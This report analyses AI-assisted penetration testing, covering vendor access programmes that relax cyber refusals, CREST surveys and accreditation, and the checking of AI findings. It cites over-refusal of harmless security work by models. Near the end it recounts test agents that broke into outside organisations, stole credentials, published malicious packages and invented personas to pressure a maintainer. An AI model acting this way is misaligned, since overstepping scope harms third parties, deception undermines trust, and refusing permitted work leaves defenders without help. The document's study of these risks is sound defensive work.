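A red team imitating a particular class of attacker has to decide which AI that attacker would have. The evidence supports some assumptions better than others.

| Assumption | Criminal group | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model below the most capable tier, with a harness that runs several agents | Documented | Documented |
| Large amounts of model use paid for by victims | Documented | Inferred |
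| Open-weight model that no maker supervises | Inferred from its availability | Documented as suspected activity by one China-linked group |
| Best closed model, without its cyber safeguards | Not justified today; an equivalent is likely within months | Inferred |
| Own model trained on secret attack methods | Not justified | Possible, but without public evidence |

Testers can reasonably assume that a criminal group has, at minimum, skilled people directing several agents at once and enough computing power for repeated attempts. At AISI's price of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6, 1 per cent of an OC3 attacker's $1 million would pay for about 117 runs. A test that runs such an agent only once because of its cost therefore simulates an attacker with less money than OC3.

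Which model the red team should use also depends on how long the developer will rely on the result. If open-weight models do not fall further behind closed ones, criminals will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed models well within a year. A result that has to last that long should come from a test with the best model available now, even if no criminal has it yet.

The case for assuming that a state attacker has the best closed model without safeguards rests on an inference from the state's powers. A government may be able to compel a developer in its own country to cooperate, and it can try to steal the weights from one abroad. A developer might find it convenient to assume that a state has done neither, but public evidence could not show that the assumption was wrong. Testers who cannot get such a model should treat their result as a lower bound on what a state could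 achieve.

Testers should be more cautious about assuming that state attackers move as fast as the attackers in the criminal cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that sophisticated espionage groups prioritize persistence and avoid detection by using unmonitored devices and a network's own functions. A red team emulating such a group might use AI over several weeks to look for routes that are unlikely to be detected, then move much more slowly than its AI agents could.

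## Which AI models may legitimate testers use?

Once a red team has decided which AI its simulated attacker would have, it needs a comparable model to test with. The companies that make the strongest models block most offensive security work by default. Testers can get some of these blocks lifted through access programmes, in which a company vets security workers and gives them capabilities it withholds from other users.

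### Why a prompt cannot prove permission

A model cannot verify a user's identity, targets or authorisation from text. A request to break into a server reads the same whether or not the sender has a contract with the server's owner, and pasting the contract into the prompt would not help, because an attacker can forge one. The Chinese group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 lied to the model about the purpose of its work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

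The same post shows how the response to a request depends on the account. When OpenAI asked for code that exploits a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for verified defenders wrote it. When OpenAI asked for a test of that code against a live machine, the defenders' version refused too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for specialist testers, built the attack.

Blocking by default also stops harmless work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work and that the company is still trying to reduce false alarms on secure coding. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes Claude Code refusing to look for interesting patterns in new settings of Git, a common tool for managing code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders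 a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

OpenAI blocks requests both by screening them with a separate system and by training the model itself to refuse some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with the screening on and 2.0 per cent with it off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent, and its predecessor GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent. A tester whose approval removes only the screening therefore gains almost nothing for this kind of work. The test is OpenAI's own and contains only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how often a tester would encounter refusals over a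 whole engagement.

### The three companies' programmes

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. When the company expanded it in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Since August the programme has had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review and incident response, and adults can apply as individuals. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, red-teaming and advanced vulnerability research. According to OpenAI's current help page, only Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.

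Testers with Red access need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and reports that OpenAI rates it Critical, the top level of the company's scale for dangerous cyber abilities. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is starting with a small number of customers because of concerns about misuse. Testers with only Red access may be missing less than the model's name suggests, because Irregular found it broadly comparable with GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps, which are the tasks that most resemble an intrusion.

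Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic explains in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Glasswing started with about 50 participants and added 150 in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access. Other security workers could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* shows that it covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models until August.

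In October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one with three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing, adversary emulation and the development of exploits and offensive tools, for up to 75 approved users per organisation.
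- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users.

Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners at its launch in September (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Partners get Gemini models for cyber work and CodeMender, a harness for finding and repairing flaws in code. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* permits "authorized threat simulation" and lets penetration testing teams use the models. But Google's description is mostly about patching, so Fairwind looks less useful to a red team than the other two programmes.

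The table compares the tiers a red team would need. OpenAI's contract terms come from its application page, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, which is in Albanian with the legal text in English.

| | OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Anthropic, Red Team Access | Google, Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Approved organisations; individuals only by exception | Testing firms, in-house red teams and government red teams | Governments, critical infrastructure, major technology platforms and security partners |
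| Identity check | Government-issued ID and business details | The same, plus evidence of security testing work | Background check on the organisation's security history and ethical record |
| What is unlocked | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after separate approval | Offensive testing with models up to Mythos 5.2 | Gemini cyber models for threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis |
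| What stays forbidden | Any attack without the owner's permission; help for sanctioned entities | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference | Work outside defence and academic research; sharing or selling access |
| Work for clients | Through a partner programme | After separate approval of each service | No specific terms found |
| Customers who want no data retained | Separate arrangement; GPT-6 Cyber then needs an extra safety system | Only with an exemption, and only for internal use | No specific terms found |
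| Limits by country | No list of countries in the programme's terms | No list of countries in the programme's terms | No list found |
| Review time | No published target | Two weeks, currently longer | No published target |

### What the terms mean for a red team

Anthropic's list of forbidden activities does little to restrict a red team whose goal is to copy model weights, since that requires no extortion or physical damage. OpenAI's contract prohibits "cyber abuse", which includes credential theft, deceiving staff, evading detection and moving between machines, but it exempts authorised security testing. Those activities are most of what a red team does, so the client's written permission, already part of the rules of engagement, also determines whether the testers are breaking their contract with OpenAI. A breach is a serious risk for a small firm, because customers must cover third parties'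 losses from any use that violates the terms, without the usual limit on liability.

Neither company asks to see the contract for every test. Anthropic requires an in-house team to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check only afterwards, if at all, whether the team kept this promise.

Testing firms face an extra hurdle because both companies first grant access for internal use. A firm with Red Team Access cannot use it on a client's systems until Anthropic has also approved the service, which takes about a week. OpenAI's help page is less clear. It allows explicitly authorised work on systems the user does not own, but it also restricts Daybreak to internal use and refers outward-facing work to the Daybreak partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists NCC Group and SpecterOps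 among the partners, who can use either tier in tests for clients. A firm outside the programme would be wise to get OpenAI's written agreement before using Daybreak for a client.

Clients cannot use the models under these arrangements. OpenAI describes managed services in which the partner firm's staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. Anthropic explicitly bars customers from prompting the model or seeing its raw output, and allows them only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. This makes a test harder for the client to check. The firm can still disclose the model version, token limit and number of runs, but a client who wants to know whether the agent overlooked an obvious lead may have to rely on the firm's account.

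Data retention is another constraint. Under zero data retention, a model maker keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or the model's answers. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded such customers from the verification programme. They can now join if they already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models, but the exemption covers only internal use. An AI developer's own red team could therefore keep its work from being stored, but an outside firm working for the same developer apparently could not. This matters to a developer whose test data might reveal how it protects its weights from competitors, including the model's supplier.

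The programmes' terms don't exclude customers by nationality, and Anthropic accepts British accreditations such as CHECK as evidence of a firm's competence. But Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access, the highest tier, with the US government, and sets no target for how long this takes. In a Korean news report, *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, 정 (2026) writes that existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new application. A European team that wants to test interbank payment systems could therefore wait much longer than an early Glasswing member, and a foreign government would have a say in whether the team gets the tool.

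Small, little-known firms can qualify for Red Team Access. An established firm needs one proof, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with no such proof can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. It must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Individuals can use only the lower tiers, so freelance testers are excluded from Red Team Access even though they may be as skilled as anyone at the larger firms.

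Approval does not remove every block, and it is not permanent. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI may suspend access without a refund. A red team that depends on one model could lose it partway through a test, so it needs a second supplier or a plan for finishing without a model.

### Testers compared with attackers

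In the documented cases of misuse, attackers did not wait for approval. The table compares their position with that of testers. A situation is "documented" if a source describes it directly and "inferred" if it follows from other evidence.

| | Vetted tester | Unvetted tester | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model strength | Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval (documented) | Strong general models, but without most of their offensive use (documented) | Commercial models below the top tier (documented) | Best closed models, by compulsion or theft (inferred) |
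| Refusals | Few on advanced requests: GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent (documented) | Nearly all advanced requests: GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent (documented) | Fewer than an honest tester, because it can lie about its purpose (inferred) | Reduced by lying to a commercial model (documented) |
| Monitoring | Closer than for ordinary customers, with named users (documented) | Ordinary monitoring of hosted models (inferred) | Makers detect and ban some accounts (documented) | None on models it runs itself (inferred) |
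| Cost | $20 per million tokens of input and $100 of output for GPT-6 Cyber (documented) | Normal retail prices (inferred) | 40 to 60 per cent below retail from one reseller, or nothing with stolen keys (documented) | Small relative to its budget (inferred) |
| Delay | More than two weeks at present for Anthropic's Red Team Access (documented) | None for ordinary models (inferred) | Little, since brokers sell working access (inferred) | Little for models already under its control (inferred) |

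Public evidence suggests that vetted testers can use stronger models than the criminals they imitate. The fourth premise of the case against current tests is that testers work with weaker AI than attackers have. If vetted testers use the models they are allowed to use, that premise is false for criminal groups, though it remains plausible for states. The premise holds for unvetted testers against both kinds of attacker, because a strong model that refuses the work adds little to their multiplier.

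Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The figures for GPT-6 Cyber come from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, which also lists a lower rate of $2 per million tokens for reused stored input. At that rate, a run of 100 million tokens would cost $200, though a real run would cost more because it also produces output. Labour for a ten-week test by four people would cost about $96,000 at the Stanford study's $60 an hour, so a client could pay for several runs without adding much to the total. Some defenders may pay less, since OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits.

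The monitoring gap is harder to close. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance in return for models without their usual filters. Criminals who use commercial models face surveillance too. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. But a ban does not undo a theft, and the attacker can open or steal another account. A testing firm that loses its approval, by contrast, may lose its clients.

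### Open-weight models and commercial platforms

Testers who lack approval cannot lie about their work as attackers do. Giving false information in an application is a material breach of OpenAI's contract, and a testing firm depends on its reputation for staying within agreed limits. Such a firm has two legitimate alternatives.

The first is an open-weight model run on the firm's own computers. The firm needs no approval for it, no model maker sees the client's data, and nobody can withdraw the model halfway through a test. The main drawback is that the model is weaker, given the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated. Flynn adds that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs and that teams have to build their own tools around them. Flynn is a vice-president at Google, which sells an alternative, and free attack frameworks have since reduced the need to build tools.

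An open-weight model can still be the right choice for adversary emulation if the attacker is a criminal group that would use one, because a stronger model would make the test less like the real attack. The result will soon be out of date, though testers could partly compensate by running the model for longer or giving it some help.

The second alternative is a commercial testing platform, whose vendor supplies the model and the harness. The buyer does not have to build an agent but gives up much of the control over it. For products built on its programme, Anthropic currently approves only defensive uses, and only if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. An expert therefore could not point the agent at a promising machine, the kind of help that let ARTEMIS find weaknesses it had missed. Some platforms let customers use their own Red Team Access, but those customers must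 still pass Anthropic's vetting.

Platforms also make the buyer dependent on one vendor's harness, which may miss most of what another would find, as happened in Doyensec's comparison. A red team that buys a platform might use it to search for ordinary flaws in bulk and have its own staff connect them into an attack path.

### Should more testers get access?

The argument for wider access starts with defenders outside the programmes. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the first organisations to join Trusted Access for Cyber in April, including seven banks, all American. European banks that lacked Mythos in the same period could still commission tests, but their testers had to use weaker or more restricted models. The two Astra models' times on Zero Energy suggest that using a model even one version behind can add many hours to testers' work.

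Some of these banks may still have faced attackers no stronger than their testers, since the criminals in the documented cases did not have Mythos either. The gap mattered most for banks that a state might attack, and for test results that a bank meant to rely on for a year or more.

Access has also helped defenders find many flaws. 정 reports that Anthropic counted more than 129,000 software vulnerabilities found through Glasswing between April and July, and classed 33,000 of them as high-risk. An early project with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Both figures come from companies with an interest in showing that their programmes work, and the number of flaws found does not measure how much safer anyone became. Mozilla has at least shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

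However, each additional approved organisation increases the risk that access will leak. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of an account to an attacker, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, Glasswing's original size, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. With 200, its size after the June expansion, it is about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but even a low rate makes a leak likely once a programme has hundreds of members.

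A leaked account does less damage than leaked weights, because the maker can monitor the account and shut it off. By default, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key should not work from an attacker's own machine. Anthropic requires Red Team customers in its developer console to turn off API keys, the kind of credential that brokers resell. These measures are weaker against a dishonest tester or an attacker who has taken over an approved tester's computer.

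OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards can do harm through misalignment as well as misuse. In July, its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task in a test environment. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard assignment alongside easy targets it must leave alone. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents this restraint as a central aim of the new model's training. Without additional safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber violated the restriction in 5.51 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. Without them, 1,000 runs of GPT-6 Cyber would still have about an even chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50 per cent).

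The two sides conflict less over access for testing firms than over access for the general public. Under Anthropic's limit of 75 users, one firm could staff about 18 four-person teams, each able to complete five ten-week tests a year. The firm could run about 90 tests a year with the leak risk of a single organisation, whereas giving 90 clients their own access would create 90 places to attack. A bank or AI developer without access could hire an approved firm to simulate a strong attacker. There is a good case for quickly approving qualified testing firms, including those outside the United States, while keeping the tight limits on individual users and resale.

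Delays in getting access to a model also make testing less useful. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, restrictions on a closed model keep comparable abilities from most attackers for roughly that long. A firm that spends two months getting access to a new model loses about a quarter to a half of the time its clients would have had to use the test results before attackers caught up.

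## How far have professional testers adopted AI?

Most testing firms now use AI somewhere in their work, but mainly to prepare tests and write them up, and few let it attack on its own. Even a firm with access to a strong model may use it only to tidy up its reports. Much of the evidence comes from CREST, an international not-for-profit body that accredits security testing firms and published two surveys of them in 2026.

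### Two surveys by CREST

The first survey covers penetration testing in general. Simpson (2026) announced it for CREST in March. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* lists the main uses of AI, and Catherine Jones (2026) discusses the results in *CREST Research*. The second survey, from November, covers threat-led penetration testing, with a focus on financial services. CREST combined it with two industry roundtables, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*. A Taiwanese news report, Yam News's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI* (2026), gives further figures.

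| | Penetration testing in general, March | Threat-led testing, November |
|---|---|---|
| Providers surveyed | 62 in 19 countries | 26 in 10 countries |
| Use of AI | 69% use it in their testing work | 81% use it beyond experiments |
| Main uses | Reporting (47%); scanning and listing what is on a network (44%) | Reporting and assessment, then reconnaissance and preparation |
| Autonomous testing | 9% use autonomous agents | None of the 11 regulated providers that answered allows it; one commercial provider does |
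| Expectations | 85% expect clients to ask about AI | 65% expect AI to support at least 40% of tasks within a year |

The 81 per cent is 21 of CREST's 26 firms. If CREST had drawn those firms at random, the true share among all such firms could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 91 per cent. Firms also choose whether to answer, and those with something to say about AI are probably more willing. Response rates may also be low. For *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), researchers reached 252 organisations through CREST's membership, and only two offered to be interviewed.

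Providers also have a commercial reason to give both headline answers, since using AI makes them look up to date and keeping it under human control makes them look safe to let into a bank. The survey may also count a firm that tried AI on one live test the same as one that uses it on every test, so it does not show what share of tests involve AI.

The surveys are better evidence of a trend, because although each sample has its own bias, they all point to a quick change in practice. In early 2025, the 18 organisations that DSIT's researchers interviewed were "deeply sceptical" of AI and worried about privacy, cost and the security of public models. By 2026, 61 per cent of the 536 practitioners surveyed by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, used AI in red-team work, up from a minority the year before.

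The difference between CREST's own figures, 69 and 81 per cent, is weaker evidence of growth. The two surveys asked about different kinds of testing and defined AI use differently, and they covered so few firms that the gap could easily be due to chance.

None of the 11 regulated providers allows autonomous testing, but this is weak evidence that they are more cautious than the rest. If 9 per cent of regulated providers did allow it, a random group of 11 would still contain none about 35 per cent of the time (0.91¹¹). The first survey may also be out of date on this point, because CREST discussed its findings at a roundtable in February 2026, two months before a model first completed AISI's simulated company attack.

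"Autonomous" can mean several things. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic described, people approved a few key steps and the AI worked for hours in between. A testing firm with the same approval points could truthfully say that it does not allow autonomous testing. So could a firm whose staff approve every command, though it would be far slower. The published figures do not separate the two, so they do not show how much a ban on autonomous testing slows firms down.

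### Cheaper reports and stronger attacks

Testers can use AI to write reports, which makes a test cheaper, or to find and exploit weaknesses, which changes the kind of attacker the test simulates. An adoption figure that combines these uses is little help in judging whether tests keep up with attackers.

Suppose a four-person team has 1,600 hours for an engagement and spends a fifth of them, 320 hours, on the report. If AI wrote the whole report instantly, the firm could cut its price by a fifth and still attack for 1,280 hours, so the test would represent the same attacker as before. If the firm instead put the saved time into attacking, it would have 25 per cent more hours for attacks, which is useful but much less than the fourfold advantage assumed for attackers in the earlier example. Jones reports that some firms have cut preparation and reporting from weeks to days, and that many use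 the saved time to improve their work rather than lower their prices. Clients of those firms get a somewhat stronger test.

The expectation that AI will support 40 per cent of tasks needs similar care. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the attacking work by a factor of *s*, and the team does the rest as before, the team's overall multiplier is

*M* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

With *f* = 0.4 and *s* = 4, the multiplier is about 1.4. Even if AI did its 40 per cent instantly, the multiplier would be only 1.7, because people would still need as long as before for the other 60 per cent. To reach a multiplier of 4, AI has to take over at least three-quarters of the work. Tasks differ in length, though. Agents can also do work that a team would otherwise skip, such as probing thousands of unimportant machines. The limit doesn't apply to that extra work, where testers may have most to gain.

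Reconnaissance falls between the two kinds of use. It is part of a real attack, so doing it faster strengthens the test, but a team that still has to exploit every weakness by hand will spend its time on that instead.

### Does AI make the imitation more realistic?

Among providers that use AI to emulate attackers, 86 per cent report better accuracy and realism. The sample is small, so that could be 18 of 21 firms or 6 of 7. The firms judged their own work, and none of the published results compares their scenarios with what the attackers later did.

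"Realism" also covers two different improvements. Firms told CREST that AI helps them analyse intelligence faster and map an attacker's known methods more precisely, which makes the exercise resemble that attacker more closely. They also use AI to develop tools and adapt their attack paths as they go, which could make the exercise more powerful. The first improvement doesn't guarantee the second, since a red team could copy a criminal group's habits perfectly and still have a fraction of its computing budget.

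AI can also make the resemblance worse. Pogorelec reports that biases in models and training data may introduce generic patterns, so that scenarios meant to represent different attackers look alike. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, says in the Yam News report that a convincing-looking attack does not necessarily reflect a real threat. A client could test this cheaply by giving intelligence analysts several AI-assisted scenarios and asking them to guess which group each one is meant to imitate.

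### What CREST's accreditation certifies

CREST opened applications for an accreditation in AI-enabled services on 28 July 2026. The accreditation has two parts (Simpson, 2026). Domain 7 of the requirements for all service providers covers a firm's governance, oversight and transparency when it uses AI. Annex B of the penetration testing standard sets requirements for using AI in tests, so that AI supports professional judgement and does not lower the quality of the work.

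The scheme builds on nine principles that CREST published in March and updated in May. Under these principles, a firm:

- defines what it uses AI for and how that may affect the client;
- tells clients about relevant AI use, including its limitations;
- keeps records that let others trace and review the AI's work;
- has competent staff oversee the AI and keep it within the agreed scope;
- uses and stores client data only as agreed;
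- protects prompts and outputs as well as client data;
- develops and maintains its AI tools securely;
- assesses the outside companies whose AI it depends on;
- plans for the loss of an AI system, where practical with a fallback.

All nine concern careful use, and none requires a firm to use a model of a certain strength, complete a practice network or spend a minimum amount on computing. In its summary on the CREST AI Hub, CREST likewise promises AI use that is "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised". A client can take the accreditation as evidence that a firm handles AI responsibly, but not that the firm can attack as well as a criminal group that uses AI.

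Packetlabs was one of the first firms to be accredited. Kucinic, a vice-president there, writes in *What CREST’s New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity* that 95 per cent of the company's testing is "manual-driven". That testing may be excellent, and the company requires all its testers to hold a practical hacking certificate. But a firm that runs dozens of AI agents under good supervision could earn the same accreditation, and the two firms' tests would represent very different attackers.

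CREST has reasons not to certify the strength of a firm's AI-assisted testing. A score earned in July could be out of date by December, since most of it would depend on models that other companies keep replacing. Careless use is also a more immediate danger to the client than weak use, because an agent that strays outside its scope can damage a live system. As a workable compromise, firms could publish their results on a standard practice network each time they adopt a new model, alongside their accreditation rather than as a condition of it.

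In the meantime, clients can use the principle on records. A testing firm that must keep its AI use traceable should be able to state which model version and token limit it used in a failed attack, and how many runs it made. The principle on fallbacks also matters, because model makers can withdraw a tester's access halfway through an engagement.

The accreditation is optional, but CREST can act against accredited firms through its complaints and discipline process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. More than 50 members had started the accreditation process by the launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to pass, including JUMPSEC, which was also interviewed for DSIT in 2025.

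CREST's accreditation does not yet cover the threat-led penetration tests in the November survey, because CREST lists its AI requirements for those tests as still to come. Buyers may also confuse it with a second accreditation, for firms that test the security of AI products such as chatbots, whatever tools those firms use. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) describes this second accreditation.

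### Financial firms that search their own systems

Companies can also use frontier models to look for weaknesses without hiring a testing firm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms about this and published a review of their answers in September 2026. The review sets no new rules, and it describes common experiences without giving the number of firms or counting their findings.

Firms told the FCA that they now find weaknesses faster than they can deal with them. Experts dismiss a substantial share of the models' findings, but the genuine weaknesses still strain the teams that repair them. Some firms therefore start with small, targeted trials to learn where their repair process stalls.

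The models also combined several low-rated flaws into a usable attack path. Ordinary scanners miss such combinations. Several firms now prioritize repairs by how much disruption a whole attack path could cause, rather than by the rating of each flaw. This makes AI useful even to a firm whose list of findings is already too long.

The firms say the choice of model matters less than the tools, controls and people around it. A British government trial had a similar result. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to search their published code. Many frontier and near-frontier models performed about equally well at scanning code when they had a well-designed harness.

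A red team should be careful about applying this to its own choice of model. Scanning code is only one step of an attack, and models differ much more when they have to complete the whole attack, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's Zero Energy range. A firm that finds an older model good enough to review its code could badly underestimate what a newer one would do on its network.

Much of this work also avoids live systems. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises discussions with firms, reports that they generally see direct use on production networks as riskier and are exploring isolated copies instead. The firms' searches can reduce the number of weaknesses that a red team or an attacker will find, but they don't test whether staff would notice an intruder. Firms still depend on outside tests for that, including regulated ones. According to UK Finance, the Bank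 is considering AI scenarios for the regulated tests.

### The work of checking findings

The government trial produced 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model usage. That is about £32 per finding, a price no human team could match, but it excludes staff time. In one team, a member checked every line of the results by hand. If a specialist who costs £50 an hour needed three hours to check each finding, checking would cost £150 per finding, nearly five times as much as the model usage. This estimate excludes time spent on candidates that the teams discarded.

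Accuracy therefore matters more than the price of the model. If producing a candidate finding costs *g*, checking it costs *v*, and a share *p* of candidates turn out to be genuine, each genuine finding costs

(*g* + *v*) / *p*.

If *g* is £10 and *v* is £150, a genuine finding costs about £196 at the accuracy of the better ARTEMIS version, which had 9 valid findings out of 11. It costs about £293 at the accuracy of the cheaper version, which had 6 out of 11. If the cheaper version were free to run, each genuine finding would cost only about £18 less.

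Checking findings also uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. In the worked example, AI turned the testers' 400 hours into 1,600 effective hours, enough to find the 800-hour path. If their agents produce 100 candidate findings and each takes two and a half hours to verify and document, 150 hours remain for attacking. That amounts to 600 effective hours, so the testers miss the path. The same AI can be worth more to an attacker, who has no report to write and can try each idea and move on, at some risk of setting off an alarm.

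Few testers seem ready to handle large numbers of AI findings. *AI pentesting in 2026*, a survey by the vendor Pentest-Tools.com of 158 security practitioners who already use AI, found that only 20.3 per cent had a procedure for sorting them. One participant in CREST's February roundtable described the current arrangement as "The AI guard rail is me." In CREST's November survey, 92 per cent of providers named checking AI output as an essential skill for the coming year, and 88 per cent expected to need more testers who know AI. Jones adds that firms have to pay for developers, data scientists and review systems, which can raise their short-term costs.

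Muncaster (2026) reports in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* that the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing fell by 20 percentage points, to 9 per cent. The figures come from Cobalt, which also sells human testing. They are consistent with the CREST surveys, since a company can give up AI-only testing and still want its human testers to use AI.

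AI can do part of the checking. One team in the government trial passed each finding through six agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a weakness after finding a backup mechanism. Such a chain filters out weak findings before they reach a person, but it may also discard a real one, and nobody will notice unless someone checks a sample of the rejected findings.

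A red team has less to verify than a penetration tester, who has to check every finding that goes into the report. The red team needs only the findings that help it reach its goal, and it verifies those by using them. It can give the client the rest in a list clearly marked as unverified, and keep most of its time for the attack.

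## How can AI agents be used safely on a client's live systems?

Few testing firms let an AI agent attack a client's systems unsupervised. The agent might attack someone other than the client, and it usually sends what it finds to the company that runs the model. In CREST's November survey, according to Pogorelec, 68 per cent of providers of threat-led tests ranked control of scope and operations among their top three risks, and the same share ranked client data and confidentiality among them.

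### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents in their tests had acted against outside people and organisations. None of these agents was working for a client. The testers had switched off some misuse safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. A red team that gets a less restricted model through an access programme works under similar conditions.

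On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported a break-in but did not know who was behind it. The intruder had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had given them a hacking benchmark, and they took answers to it from Hugging Face's production database. They also entered four accounts on other online services.

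Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. At one, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

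AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates may not carry over to client work, because in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

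The Hugging Face case seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because the victim hired forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI's announcement. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt.

All four organisations changed their practices. Hugging Face closed the route, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and set up alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, which slowed its research, and stopped using the prototype. Anthropic is expanding its monitoring of test transcripts and checking its suppliers more rigorously. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access. The three testers have arranged or are planning outside reviews by METR.

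### Why written scope is not enough

Some of these agents had no proper limits. AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet, and Anthropic's prompt did not restrict where Claude could look for its target. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A written scope is therefore worth having, but the same incidents show several ways it can fail.

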